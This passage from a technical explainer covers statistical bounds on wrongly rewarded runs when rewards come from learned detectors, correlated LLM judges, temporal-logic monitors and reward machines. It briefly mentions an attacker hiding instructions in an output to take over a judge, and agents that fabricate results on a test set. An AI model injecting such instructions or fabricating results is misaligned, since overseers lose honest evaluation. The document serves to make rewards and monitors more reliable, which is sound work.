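Suppose the developer collects 300 independent images of mugs off the shelf, 300 of open drawers and 300 of broken glasses, and none of the detectors gives a false positive. At 95% confidence, the binomial bound on each detector's false positive rate is 1.0%. The three bounds add up to 3.0% for the rule, but each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%.

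To keep 95% confidence in the rule as a whole, the developer divides the 5% by three:

*u* = 1 − (0.05/3)^(1/300) = 1.36%.

Multiplying this by three gives 4.1%, so with 95% confidence, the robot receives its reward in at most 4.1% of failed runs. The calculation uses the union bound twice, once for the detectors' errors and once for the chance that a certificate is wrong.

The share of rewards that are undeserved can still be much higher. For the early policy that succeeds in 100 of 1,000 runs, the bound allows 37 undeserved rewards alongside 90 deserved ones, so 29% of its rewards could be undeserved.

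The bound also grows quickly as the rule gets longer. A rubric with ten judged items, each with 300 clean negatives, has a bound of 17.5%. Missed rewards add up in the same way, because a successful run goes unrewarded if any detector misses it. If each of three detectors misses 5% of successful runs, up to 15% of successful runs go unrewarded.

### What multiplication assumes

Multiplying the three rates instead of adding them can understate the error, because a failed run may violate only one condition. If only the glass is broken, a single false positive is enough for the run to pass, and this can happen in up to 1.36% of such runs however good the other two detectors are. Multiplying gives about 2.5 in a million, which would be right only if all three conditions were false in every failed run and the detectors' errors in those runs were independent.

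Multiplying the detectors' accuracies is more defensible, but it gives almost the same result as adding their error rates. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9864³, or 4.0%, compared with 4.1% from the sum.

Independent errors would help much more if several judges checked the same condition and the reward required all of them to agree. If two judges have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 1%, this is 0.01% if the judges are independent and 0.41% if ρ is 0.4.

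Correlations of this size are normal for language-model judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine frontier models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of pairs, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For *k* judges with average correlation ρ, the number of effective votes is

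*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Multiplying their error rates, which assumes the errors are independent, predicts only 0.04 such pairs. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because annotators disagreed a lot on a third of the pairs. The panel fell far short of the accuracy that independent votes would give, and Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on this dataset. On RewardBench, the nine judges again had about two effective votes.

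Newer and more accurate judges still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench comparisons. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation and *p* = 8%, the formula for two judges predicts about 7.4 times. The correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.68, because each judge made only about 30 errors.

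Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models, but 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge. By the two-judge calculation, a typical pair of frontier judges would both be wrong on about 5.5% of comparisons. A frontier judge and an open-weight judge would both be wrong on about 4.8%, even though the open-weight judge is wrong three times as often. However, the mixed pair would miss many rewards because the weaker judge also rejects many good answers.

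Models with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the rubric criteria that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 50.3%.

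One judge's errors on different items can also be correlated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in essay scoring, which is the tendency of a judge's marks for different qualities to rise and fall together more than the essay explains. The average correlation was 0.264, and it ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The study does not establish whether human raters do better. When such a judge wrongly passes one item, it is more likely to wrongly pass the others, so an answer that fails every item can receive the full reward far more often than multiplying the error rates for each item suggests.

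The union bound remains valid despite all of this, provided that the developer measures each item's error rate under the conditions of use. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based judging, describes how criteria interfere with one another in a long rubric. So an error rate measured by asking about one item at a time may not hold when the judge sees the whole rubric in one prompt.

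The number of effective votes describes how much averaging the votes reduces random variation. It doesn't give the probability that every judge wrongly answers yes, which is what matters for an "and" rule. A developer can measure that probability directly by running the panel on labelled negatives and counting the cases in which every judge says yes. If there are none in 300, the usual bound is 1.0%, with no assumption about correlation between the judges.

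### Adding a judge to a deterministic check

Even when the judges' errors are completely unknown, one thing is certain about joining checks with "and". Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, study AI agents that keep working on a task until a separate check accepts the result. All of their own checks are deterministic programs, such as a test suite or a script that looks for required fields. Their theorem concerns what happens when someone adds a language-model judge and requires both to accept. If α is the share of defective outputs that a check accepts and β is the share of good outputs that it rejects, then

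α(both) ≤ α(deterministic) and β(both) ≥ β(deterministic).

The theorem holds because any defective output that passes both checks has also passed the deterministic one, so adding the judge can't create a new false acceptance. This is true however inaccurate the judge is, and even if an attacker takes control of it by hiding instructions in the output, because the output must still pass the deterministic check.

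With "or", both inequalities reverse, and an output that fails the deterministic check can still pass if the judge accepts too easily. The software that Bhardwaj and colleagues released allows checks to be combined only with "and".

*Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports error rates for two checkers on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If both were tested on the same answers, requiring both to accept ("and") would reject between 16.2% and 26.6% of correct answers and accept no wrong ones. Requiring at least one to accept ("or") would reject at most 10.4% of correct answers but accept 33.6% of wrong ones.

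The theorem guarantees only that the combination is no worse than the deterministic check, which may be poor. After repairing their checks, Bhardwaj and colleagues found no false acceptances among 171 mechanically produced defects. But the procedure that produced these defects had also guided the repairs, and it always destroyed the whole file. They then froze the checks and tested them on 60 defects that kept a file's structure but removed its content. The checks accepted 14 (23.3%), including a data-processing agreement that had all the required headings and nothing under them. A judge might catch an empty contract, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

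The comparison also assumes that both versions of the check receive the same outputs. But an agent may produce different outputs when there is an extra judge, and one that retries after every rejection gets more chances to pass with a bad output.

Adding a check, such as a second detector for broken glass, can't raise false acceptance because it leaves the set of failed runs unchanged and can only remove false satisfactions. Adding a condition to the robot's rule, such as "the tap is off", raises the bound because it turns some successful runs into failures, which the new detector may miss.

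### Calibrating the parts, the possible answers or the whole rule

Instead of bounding each part and adding the results, the developer can calibrate a composite reward by treating the whole rule as one detector. The developer labels complete runs as done or failed and counts how many failed runs receive the reward. If none of 300 failed runs receives it, the bound is 1.0%, compared with 4.1% from the 900 labels used to bound the parts separately. If the detectors produce comparable scores, the developer can use the lowest of the three as the score of an "and" rule and set a single threshold by ranking the scores of failed runs.

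The tighter bound of 1.0% depends on the mix of failures. If 225 of the 300 failed runs had the mug off the shelf and 75 had a broken glass, the 75 glass failures alone support a bound of only 3.9%. If a later policy breaks glasses more often, the 1.0% bound no longer applies, but the 4.1% bound still holds as long as each detector's false positive rate does not rise.

A third method lets each predicate be true, false or undecided, and works out every result the rule could give. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a program that counts handwritten digits greater than 5. Conformal prediction narrows four digits to the sets {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The third digit is greater than 5 whether it is 6 or 9, but the second is greater than 5 only if it is 8, so the possible counts are 2 and 3.

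If every predicate's set contains its true value, the set of possible results contains the rule's true value. So if the robot is rewarded only when "true" is the sole possible result, the union bound also limits the probability that it is wrongly rewarded. For a plain "and" rule, this is the same as requiring a confident yes from every detector. The method adds more for an "or" rule, where one confident yes is enough to make the rule true.

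The number of combinations can grow exponentially. Five images with four possible labels each give 1,024. Barnaby and colleagues reduce the work by reasoning backwards from the required output. Their tool asks a user questions to identify the program the user has in mind, and it succeeded in 98% of 112 tasks. Earlier methods, which assumed the neural network's answers were correct, succeeded in at most 65%, often because one misread image made them discard the correct program. This is good evidence for keeping several possible answers when the network is uncertain, but it doesn't measure false satisfaction.

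*Quasar* (2025), a programming language for AI agents, combines these methods. It passes sets of values through a program and adjusts all the components' thresholds together with a single scaling parameter, which it calibrates on held-out data to reach a target coverage. This avoids dividing the permitted error among the components, but the thresholds can't be adjusted separately.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, calibrate both the parts and the final answer, then discard any combination in which the two conflict. One of their tasks is to identify and count symptoms in chest X-rays. With both targets at 90%, discarding conflicting combinations cut the average number of possible symptom combinations from 5.3 to 2.9, but the true combination remained in only 83% of cases, down from 91%.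 The guarantee also falls to 80%, because an error in either set can now remove the true combination.

### Combining confidence scores, and combining verdicts

Some systems combine probabilities instead of error rates. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) starts from a controller that engineers have proved safe under certain assumptions, such as where a vehicle starts and how noisy its sensors are. A separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it holds, and a formula combines these estimates into one confidence that the proof applies.

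The simplest formula is the product *M*₁*M*₂. If neither monitor's stated probability is ever off by more than *e*₁ and *e*₂ respectively, the average gap between the product and the true frequency is at most

max[4*e*₁*e*₂, √(Var *M*₁ · Var *M*₂) + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂].

This result holds only under several further conditions, including that the two assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known. The bound is also loose. If both monitors have errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.3, it allows an average gap of 0.19.

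Ruchkin and colleagues tested several formulas on a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. In the table, "overstatement" is the largest amount by which the stated confidence exceeded the true frequency in any of ten confidence ranges, averaged over repeated runs.

| Formula | Car: average gap | Car: overstatement | Underwater: average gap | Underwater: overstatement |
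|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Product, squared | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Weighted average | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Overstatement is the dangerous error for a reward, and the product overstated by about 20 percentage points in both cases. Logistic regression had the smallest average gap, but the developer has to fit it on data that records both monitors and both assumptions together, while the product needs only separate data for each monitor. Both methods produce a reasonably calibrated score, which doesn't limit the false positive rate.

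FORMALJUDGE combines yes/no verdicts and extracted facts instead, and leaves the logic to a solver. Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over language-model judges. On a set of tasks where agents may fabricate results, accuracy rose from 61–71% to 90–97%, depending on the agent. A judge that received organised data from the runs but did the logic itself reached only 69–79%, which suggests that much of the improvement came from handling the logic exactly. But accuracy counts wrongly passed and wrongly rejected runs together, so these results give no bound on false satisfaction. A bound would require measuring how often the language model gets each fact wrong in the agent's favour.

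### What happens when the rule changes

Designers often edit a rule after seeing what an agent does with it. If the owner of the kitchen robot adds "the tap is off", part-by-part calibration can still use the labels for the mug, drawer and glass, but it also needs 300 images of running taps. The confidence must then be split among four detectors instead of three. With no false positives, each detector's bound rises from 1.36% to 1.45%, and the bound for the rule rises from 4.1% to 5.8%.

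A certificate for the whole rule no longer applies after the edit, because the calibration runs have no labels for the tap, and runs in which only the tap was left on used to count as successes. If the developer recorded whether each condition was true in each run, certifying a new rule built from the same conditions takes only a recount. But a developer who tries several versions and keeps the one with the best count has to correct for the number of versions tried.

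Whole-rule calibration can also hide how inaccurate the individual predicates are. In one experiment by Bortolotti and colleagues, a network learned to add two handwritten digits without being told what the digits were. It got the sum right 72% of the time but both digits right only 13% of the time. Conformal prediction still produced sets that contained the correct sum in 90% of cases. Changing the rule from addition to subtraction would void the guarantee, and the network usually misreads at least one of the digits it would need to subtract.

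Part-by-part bounds can also fail after a developer edits the rule. If the developer changes "and" to "or", they have to measure each detector on cases where every part is false, as with the mugs on the floor. Adding a requirement in FORMALJUDGE takes only a new fact and a new formula, which the solver automatically combines with the rest, but nobody has yet measured the new fact's error rate.

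## How do errors build up over an episode?

So far, the kitchen robot's reward has depended only on the final camera images. But many rules cover a whole episode, from the first step of a run to the last. For example, a rule might require that the glass is always intact and that the mug is eventually on the shelf. To check this rule, each detector has to run at every step, and it can be wrong each time. How much these errors matter depends on the temporal operator, such as "always" or "eventually".

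### "Eventually" and "always"

Suppose the robot never puts the mug on the shelf during a 100-step episode, and the shelf detector has a false positive rate of 1% at each step. The rule "the mug is eventually on the shelf" is satisfied if the detector gives a positive result at any step, so one false positive is enough. If the errors are independent, the probability that the rule is wrongly satisfied is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

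If the errors aren't independent, a false positive rate of 1% per step can make the probability of at least one false positive in a 100-step episode anywhere from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if the detector errs at every step of one episode in a hundred and never in the others, and 100% if it errs at exactly one step of every episode. The union bound adds 1% for each of the 100 steps, which gives an uninformative upper limit of 100%. It would give 5% if the false positive rate per step were 0.05%.

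A designer might try to fix this by requiring three yes answers in a row, but this helps little when false readings persist, as they tend to do. If a white bowl on the shelf looks like the mug in one frame, it probably looks like the mug in the next two as well. If errors were independent, the requirement would reduce the probability of a false satisfaction to at most 98 × 0.01³, or about 0.01%.

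Errors build up differently for rules that use "always". If the glass breaks at step 40 and stays broken, the rule "the glass is always intact" is falsely satisfied only if the detector outputs "intact" at all 61 remaining steps. The probability of that can't exceed the false positive rate at any one of those steps, so if the rate is 1%, the probability is at most 1%, however long the episode lasts. If the errors were independent, the probability would be negligible, but a crack that faces away from the camera can stay hidden and cause the same error in every frame.

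When a rule requires a glass to stay intact at every step, a single detector error can make a good episode fail. If the detector misclassifies an intact glass as broken in 1% of frames, independently, it makes at least one such error in 63% of the 100-step episodes in which the glass survives, and the robot gets no reward in those episodes even if it did everything right.

### False events in a reward machine

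A reward machine has the same weakness as "eventually", because one event is enough to change its state. In the coffee task, the machine leaves its waiting state when the labelling function outputs "coffee". If that output is wrong, the machine can't return to the waiting state, even if the labelling function correctly outputs "no coffee" at every later step, because it has no transition back.

Suppose the robot skips the coffee machine and takes 30 steps to reach the office. If the coffee detector has a 1% false positive rate per step and its errors are independent, it produces at least one false positive in 26% of episodes. In those episodes, the reward machine advances as if the robot had picked up coffee, and the robot gets the full reward for arriving without any. This happens even though the office detector makes no mistakes and the coffee detector is right at most steps.

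### Why the episode is the unit of calibration

A developer could try to measure the shelf detector's error by labelling frames from recorded episodes. Episodes contain many frames, but the frames within an episode are not exchangeable. The mug starts on the counter and ends near the shelf, and neighbouring frames are almost identical, so shuffling the frames would produce a video that doesn't look real.

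Treating frames as independent can make the upper bound on the false-positive rate far too low. Suppose a developer labels 300 frames from five failed episodes and finds no false positives. The binomial bound for 300 independent negatives is 1.0%. But if the frames within each episode are nearly identical, the developer effectively has five examples, for which the bound is 45%.

Whole episodes can be exchangeable, for example when the same policy produces them independently in the same kitchen. The developer can then reduce each episode to one number and calibrate on those numbers. For "eventually on the shelf", that number is the detector's highest score in an episode where the mug never reached the shelf. If the developer has 300 such episodes and sets the threshold at the third-highest of these maxima, the ranking argument used for single images gives a probability of 3/301, or about 1%,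 that at least one frame of a new failed episode scores above the threshold. This probability covers the entire episode, however the errors within it are related.

This threshold is much stricter than one set from single frames because it has to reject even the most misleading frame in almost every failed episode. As a result, the detector will miss more mugs that are on the shelf.

### Embedding Temporal Logic

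*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calibrates by episode in this way but controls the opposite error. An engineer supplies one or more reference images of a condition, such as an empty gripper, and a pretrained neural network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes tend to have similar embeddings. The predicate is true at a given step if the current image's embedding lies within a set distance of the nearest reference embedding, so each predicate doesn't need its own trained detector. The engineer then joins these predicates with "and", "not", "until", "always" and "eventually".

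The distance threshold determines what counts as similar enough. One way to choose it is to take the value with the best F1 score, which balances precision against recall, on labelled frames. This method provides no statistical guarantee.

The other method is conformal. For each calibration trajectory, the developer records the largest distance among the frames where the predicate truly holds. The frame with that distance is the hardest to recognise, and any smaller threshold would miss it. The developer then applies the ranking formula used for single images to these largest distances to choose the threshold for a target of α.

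Under the resulting theorem, if a new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, then with probability at least 1 − α the predicate is true at every step of that trajectory where it should be. By the ranking argument, the largest distance among its true frames is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. When that holds, all its other true frames are within the threshold too.

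Kapoor and colleagues tested this on a Dubins car, a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. They generated 100 trajectories, 40 for calibration and 60 for testing, and set α to 10%. One predicate was true when the car was in goal area A, and another when it was close to obstacle C.

| Predicate | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In goal area A | Best F1 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
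| In goal area A | Conformal | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Near obstacle C | Best F1 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Near obstacle C | Conformal | 0.70 | 0.92 |

For the goal, the conformal threshold accepted more of the true frames, as intended, but also more false ones. These figures count frames, so they don't directly test a theorem about whole trajectories.

The theorem limits misses but not false positives, and the rule "eventually reach A" can be falsely satisfied only by a false positive. The published precision, recall and overall agreement imply that the false positive rate per frame roughly doubled, from 0.6% to 1.2%. Many of these false positives probably occur just outside the goal area, moments before the car enters it, and so don't change whether the rule is satisfied. But if a car passes close to the goal without ever entering it, a single false positive could cause the rule to be counted as satisfied.

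The theorem bounds missed detections, which are the errors that matter for the rule "always avoid C" because the predicate appears under a "not". The monitor wrongly passes a trajectory that went near the obstacle only if it misses every frame in which the car was near it. By the theorem, at most 10% of such trajectories contain even one miss.

A result on real robot recordings shows how large the unbounded error can be. A predicate meant to detect that a gripper had released an object had a recall of 1.000 but a precision of 0.162, and it agreed with the true label on only 16.3% of frames. These figures mean it was true in almost every frame. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to the open gripper looking much the same before a grasp as after a release. A robot rewarded for "eventually release the object" would have earned the reward just by approaching with an open gripper.

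In the same test, the monitor still identified the order of grasp and release correctly in every episode. However, the team had selected only episodes that contained a grasp followed by a release. A monitor that always reported this order would also have scored 100%, so the test can't detect false satisfaction.

To bound false satisfaction of "eventually reach A", a developer would reverse the procedure and record the smallest distance to the reference images in each trajectory that never reaches A. This is the closest the trajectory comes to being wrongly accepted. If the developer collected 40 such trajectories and set the monitor to accept only distances below the fourth-smallest recorded, it would wrongly pass a new failed trajectory with probability 4/41, just under 10%.

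### Robustness: by how much a rule holds

A yes/no answer hides whether a condition held easily or only just. When a predicate compares a measured quantity with a limit, the difference between them shows how close the call was. In temporal logic, this margin is called robustness, and it extends from single predicates to whole formulas:

| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| A single predicate | Distance from its limit, positive if the predicate is true |
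| Not A | Minus the margin of A |
| A and B | The smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | The larger of the two margins |
| Always A | The smallest margin of A at any step |
| Eventually A | The largest margin of A at any step |

A formula is true if its margin is positive and false if it is negative. Suppose the gripper must always stay at least 10 cm from the glass, and the mug must eventually come within 2 cm of its place on the shelf. If the gripper's closest distance was 14 cm and the mug's was 0.5 cm, the margins are 4 cm and 1.5 cm, and the margin of the whole rule is the smaller of the two, 1.5 cm.

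In practice, the robot has only estimates of these distances. If no estimate is off by more than ε at any step, then the margin of the whole formula is off by at most ε too. To see why, let *a*₁, *a*₂, … be the true margins that enter a minimum, and *b*₁, *b*₂, … the estimates. Let *b*ⱼ be the smallest estimate. Then

min *a* ≤ *a*ⱼ ≤ *b*ⱼ + ε = min *b* + ε.

Swapping the true and estimated values gives min *b* ≤ min *a* + ε, so the two minima differ by at most ε. The same argument with the inequalities reversed covers the maximum, and "not" only changes the sign. Applying this to each operator, from the innermost outwards, gives the same bound for the whole formula. The argument also covers "until", whose margin is a maximum of minima.

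In the example, if every distance estimate is accurate to within 1 cm, the true margin is at least 0.5 cm, so the rule holds. The error in the margin is at most 1 cm regardless of the episode's length or the number of predicates in the rule.

The proof requires the estimates to be within ε at every step, though. If each step has a 1% chance of a larger error, the chance of at least one such error grows with the length of the episode, as it did for "eventually". So the quantity to calibrate is again one number per episode.

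Margins also require a true value to compare the estimate with. A motion-capture system can supply true distances for the calibration episodes, but a judge's score for "the answer cites a source" has no true value. Neither does an embedding distance, because the label records only whether the gripper is holding the object.

### Conformal runtime verification

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses margins to predict, partway through a run, whether a system will satisfy a specification written in signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for numerical measurements. A neural network forecasts the rest of the trajectory, and the monitor computes the margin from the forecast. A reward given at the end of an episode needs no forecast, but the same calculation works with estimates that come from images.

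Their direct method computes one number for each calibration trajectory: the predicted margin minus the true margin. A positive number means the prediction was too high. Conformal prediction then gives a constant *C* that a new trajectory's number exceeds with probability at most δ. The monitor certifies the trajectory only if its predicted margin is above *C*.

Lindemann and colleagues' indirect method bounds the forecast error at each future step and computes the worst margin those bounds allow. It shows which part of the specification is at risk, but it has to divide δ among the steps. One test checked whether a simulated F-16 would stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, with δ at 5%. Each step's share is 0.025%, so a finite bound requires at least 3,999 calibration trajectories, while the direct method needs only 19. The researchers used 5,680 for both methods. Of the 100 test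 flights, every one that either method certified was safe, and the direct method gave less conservative margins.

They also tested the direct method on two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator, with 200 calibration trajectories and two specifications. For each pairing of controller and specification, between zero and two of the 100 test drives received a certificate and then violated the specification.

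The paper's theorem states that the specification holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the predicted margin is above *C*. The proof bounds the probability, over all runs, that a run is certified and fails, not the failure rate among certified runs, as the theorem's wording might suggest. If the monitor certified only 10% of runs, a 5% overall error could mean that half of the certified runs fail.

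*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a monitor whose only input is images. At each moment, the monitor checks rules about the recent past, such as "the front clearance was sufficient throughout the last 16 steps". It subtracts a safety deduction from its estimated margin and certifies the moment as safe if the result is still positive. The rules never use "not", so only overestimates can cause a false certificate, and the calibration ignores underestimates.

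In one experiment, a simulated robot crossed a junction among pedestrians. The table compares three ways of calculating the deduction for the 16-step rule, all with a 90% guarantee. The rule held at almost every moment, so a perfect monitor would have certified about 100% of those moments.

| What the calibration measures | Deduction | Moments certified safe |
|---|---|---|
| Error at each step separately, with a union bound | 6.68 | 36.2% |
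| Largest error at any step in the window | 2.25 | 60.0% |
| Error in the predicted minimum over the window | 0.56 | 87.4% |

The last method trains the network to estimate the minimum over the window directly, so calibration doesn't have to allow for a separate error at each step. For a one-step window, its deduction was 0.33, compared with 0.21 for the second method, because a minimum over time is harder to learn than a current value. The method has an advantage only as the window gets longer.

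These guarantees hold at one randomly chosen moment in each episode. A monitor that runs continuously needs a guarantee for every moment, so Hoxha and colleagues also calibrated on the largest error in each episode. This raised the deduction for the third method from 0.56 to 5.61 and lowered the share of certified moments from 87.4% to 36.5%.

The weaker guarantee can hold even when the monitor makes serious errors. In one test, the monitor checked a safety rule on traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, rendered as simple overhead drawings. With the 90% guarantee for a random moment, it certified 85.0% of moments as safe, and 98.5% of those certificates were correct. The wrong ones made up 1.3% of all moments, well inside the guarantee. But the rule was broken in only 4% of moments, so the monitor had certified 31.9% of all violations as safe. With whole-episode calibration, it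 made no false certifications but certified only 52.0% of moments.

A reward designer who wants to limit P(paid | failed) can avoid this problem by calibrating on failed episodes alone. The designer uses the estimated margin as the score and rewards the robot only when that margin exceeds almost all of the margins from failed episodes. Each episode needs only a "done" or "failed" label, so the method also works for predicates that have no true numerical value.

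### Reward machines that keep track of uncertainty

Researchers on reward machines have mostly treated noisy labels as a learning problem. Li and colleagues proposed replacing the machine's single current state with a probability for each state, so that one false reading no longer commits the machine completely to the wrong state. If the labelling function assigns coffee a probability of 0.65, the machine moves 65% of the probability to the "has coffee" state and leaves the rest where it was.

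However, the update treats each reading as new evidence, even when the robot reads the same scene repeatedly. Parac and colleagues describe a robot that walks into a wall beside a possible coffee machine and stays in the same cell. Three identical readings of 0.65 raise the probability of "has coffee" from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although the robot has learned nothing new. Li and colleagues had already identified this flaw and warned that it could lead to dangerous outcomes. They trained a network to estimate the reward machine's state from the whole history. They reported faster learning and higher total reward, but training the network requires the true labels.

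Prob-IRM (Parac et al., 2026) keeps the simpler update and also learns the machine. It samples possible event sequences from the sensor probabilities, and a logic-learning program searches for a small machine that fits the more likely sequences. The agent's reward is the change in the probability that the task is complete, minus the change in the probability that it has permanently failed.

The tests included the coffee task, a version with coffee and mail, and a task of visiting four places in order. At the highest noise level, a reported event was real 80% of the time. When only the sensors for the first events were noisy, Prob-IRM did as well on the two delivery tasks as agents that had a correct, handwritten machine. It did worse than those agents on the four-place task at the highest noise level, which Parac and colleagues attribute to one difficult set of maps. A method that learned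 machines without allowing for noise did well with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. A recurrent network with no machine did not reliably solve any of the three tasks.

Errors still built up over time. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the machine learned by Prob-IRM did better than the correct machine. With the correct machine, a little probability leaked into the "task complete" state at every step, so the episode could end before the robot had done anything. The learned machine happened to leak more slowly. In longer versions of the visiting task, performance was high with up to three places to visit, began to fall at four and collapsed at five, because sequences without a sensor error became too rare to learn from.

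One experiment replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, which are closer to learned predicates. Their average F1 scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Prob-IRM again found a machine close to the correct one, but neither agent learned to do the task well.

These methods help an agent learn despite noise, but they don't bound the probability that the machine reaches its accepting state when the task has failed. They also require information during training that a robot lacks if its only reward comes from learned predicates. Li and colleagues assume that the agent receives the true reward, and Parac and colleagues assume that someone, such as a human supervisor, knows for certain whether an episode ended in success.

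If a developer can get true outcomes for even a few hundred episodes, they can calibrate the finished machine as a single detector by counting how many failed episodes end in the accepting state. The resulting bound applies to new episodes like those, regardless of how the machine's state changed during the episode.

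## How many labels does a useful guarantee need?

Labelling a few hundred episodes requires someone to watch each one, and each example of a broken glass in the calibration set requires breaking a glass. Balaji studies what can be guaranteed with a few dozen to a few hundred labels. With that many, the procedure often does not certify any threshold and so provides no guarantee.

### The fewest cases that can produce a certificate

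Balaji's certificates limit the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, so only the labels of accepted outputs count. Suppose that *m* accepted calibration cases contain no error. With a permitted failure probability of δ′, the binomial bound on the error rate is 1 − δ′^(1/*m*). This is at or below the target α only if (1 − α)^*m* ≤ δ′. A developer who tests *G* thresholds and splits δ equally among them has δ′ = δ/*G*, and taking logarithms gives

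*m* ≥ ⌈log(*G*/δ) / −log(1 − α)⌉.

With a 10% target, 90% confidence and 20 thresholds, the developer needs at least 51 accepted cases with no errors. Halving the target to 5% raises this to 104. The number of thresholds matters less because the required number of cases grows only logarithmically with it. With one threshold fixed in advance, the developer would need 22 cases at the 10% target.

These are minimums for a checker that makes no errors on the calibration set. If 5% of accepted cases are wrong, a certificate at 10% takes about 195 accepted cases instead of 51. Rejected cases also need labels, so a checker that accepts a fifth of outputs needs about 255 labels to yield 51 accepted cases.

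The number of accepted cases also varies by chance. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the minimum is 29 accepted cases. The developer labels 58, expecting a perfect checker to accept half, but it accepts at least 29 only 55% of the time.

The same formula applies to the false positive rate, but *m* is then the number of failures, and the detector must accept none of them. Failures are scarce when the policy is good. A robot that fails in 5% of its runs needs about 1,000 runs to produce 51 failures.

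### Valid procedures that issue wrong certificates

A certificate with 90% confidence comes from a procedure that certifies a bad threshold for at most 10% of calibration sets. Sets that lead to no certificate count as correct outcomes, since a checker that accepts nothing makes no errors. But a developer acts only on certificates that the procedure issues. If it issues one with probability *q*, then

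P(certificate is wrong | issued) = P(issued and wrong) / *q* ≤ δ/*q*.

With δ at 10%, a procedure that issues a certificate half the time can be wrong in up to 20% of its certificates. If it issues one for 10% of calibration sets or fewer, every certificate can be wrong and the guarantee still holds. For example, a procedure that ignores the data and certifies everything at random one time in ten satisfies the definition of 90% confidence.

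Balaji simulated this with 20,000 calibration sets in each of eight settings. The scores of right and wrong answers came from two overlapping normal distributions, so the true error rate at any threshold was known exactly. The table shows four of the settings.

| Errors among all outputs | Target | Labelled cases | Sets that produced a certificate | Wrong certificates, share of all sets | Wrong certificates, share of those issued |
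|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 12% | 154 | 56% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 8% | 154 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 52% |
| 22% | 11% | 78 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 69% |
| 9% | 4.5% | 153 | 2 of 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 of 2 |

The failure rate over all sets never exceeded 0.3%, compared with the permitted 10%. The third row shows how most certificates can still be wrong. With an 11% target, the formula requires at least 46 accepted cases without error, more than half of the 78 available. When that many are accepted, the true error rate is typically about 12%, which is above the target. A certificate then appears only when all 46 happen to be right, which has a probability of about 1 in 400.

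Most of these wrong certificates missed their targets only slightly. In seven of the eight settings, the median wrong certificate had a true error rate that exceeded its target by 4% to 12% in relative terms (for example, 12% instead of 11%). The two wrong certificates in the last row exceeded their targets by 54% and 63%.

A developer who gets no certificate may collect fresh labels and try again. If they repeat this until the procedure issues one, that certificate is wrong with the probability in the last column, so a certificate issued at 90% confidence can have a 69% chance of being wrong. To avoid this, the developer has to divide δ among all attempts, including the failed ones.

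Balaji recommends reporting how often a procedure issues a certificate alongside the share of outputs it accepts. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) also requires a certificate to guarantee both a minimum share of answered queries and a maximum error rate. If the data can't support both, the procedure explicitly refuses to issue one. Without the minimum, a system can meet any error target by declining nearly every query. Similarly, a rule that never rewards the robot can't reward a failure, so a reward designer should also use labelled successes to bound the miss rate.

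### Tests on seven language models

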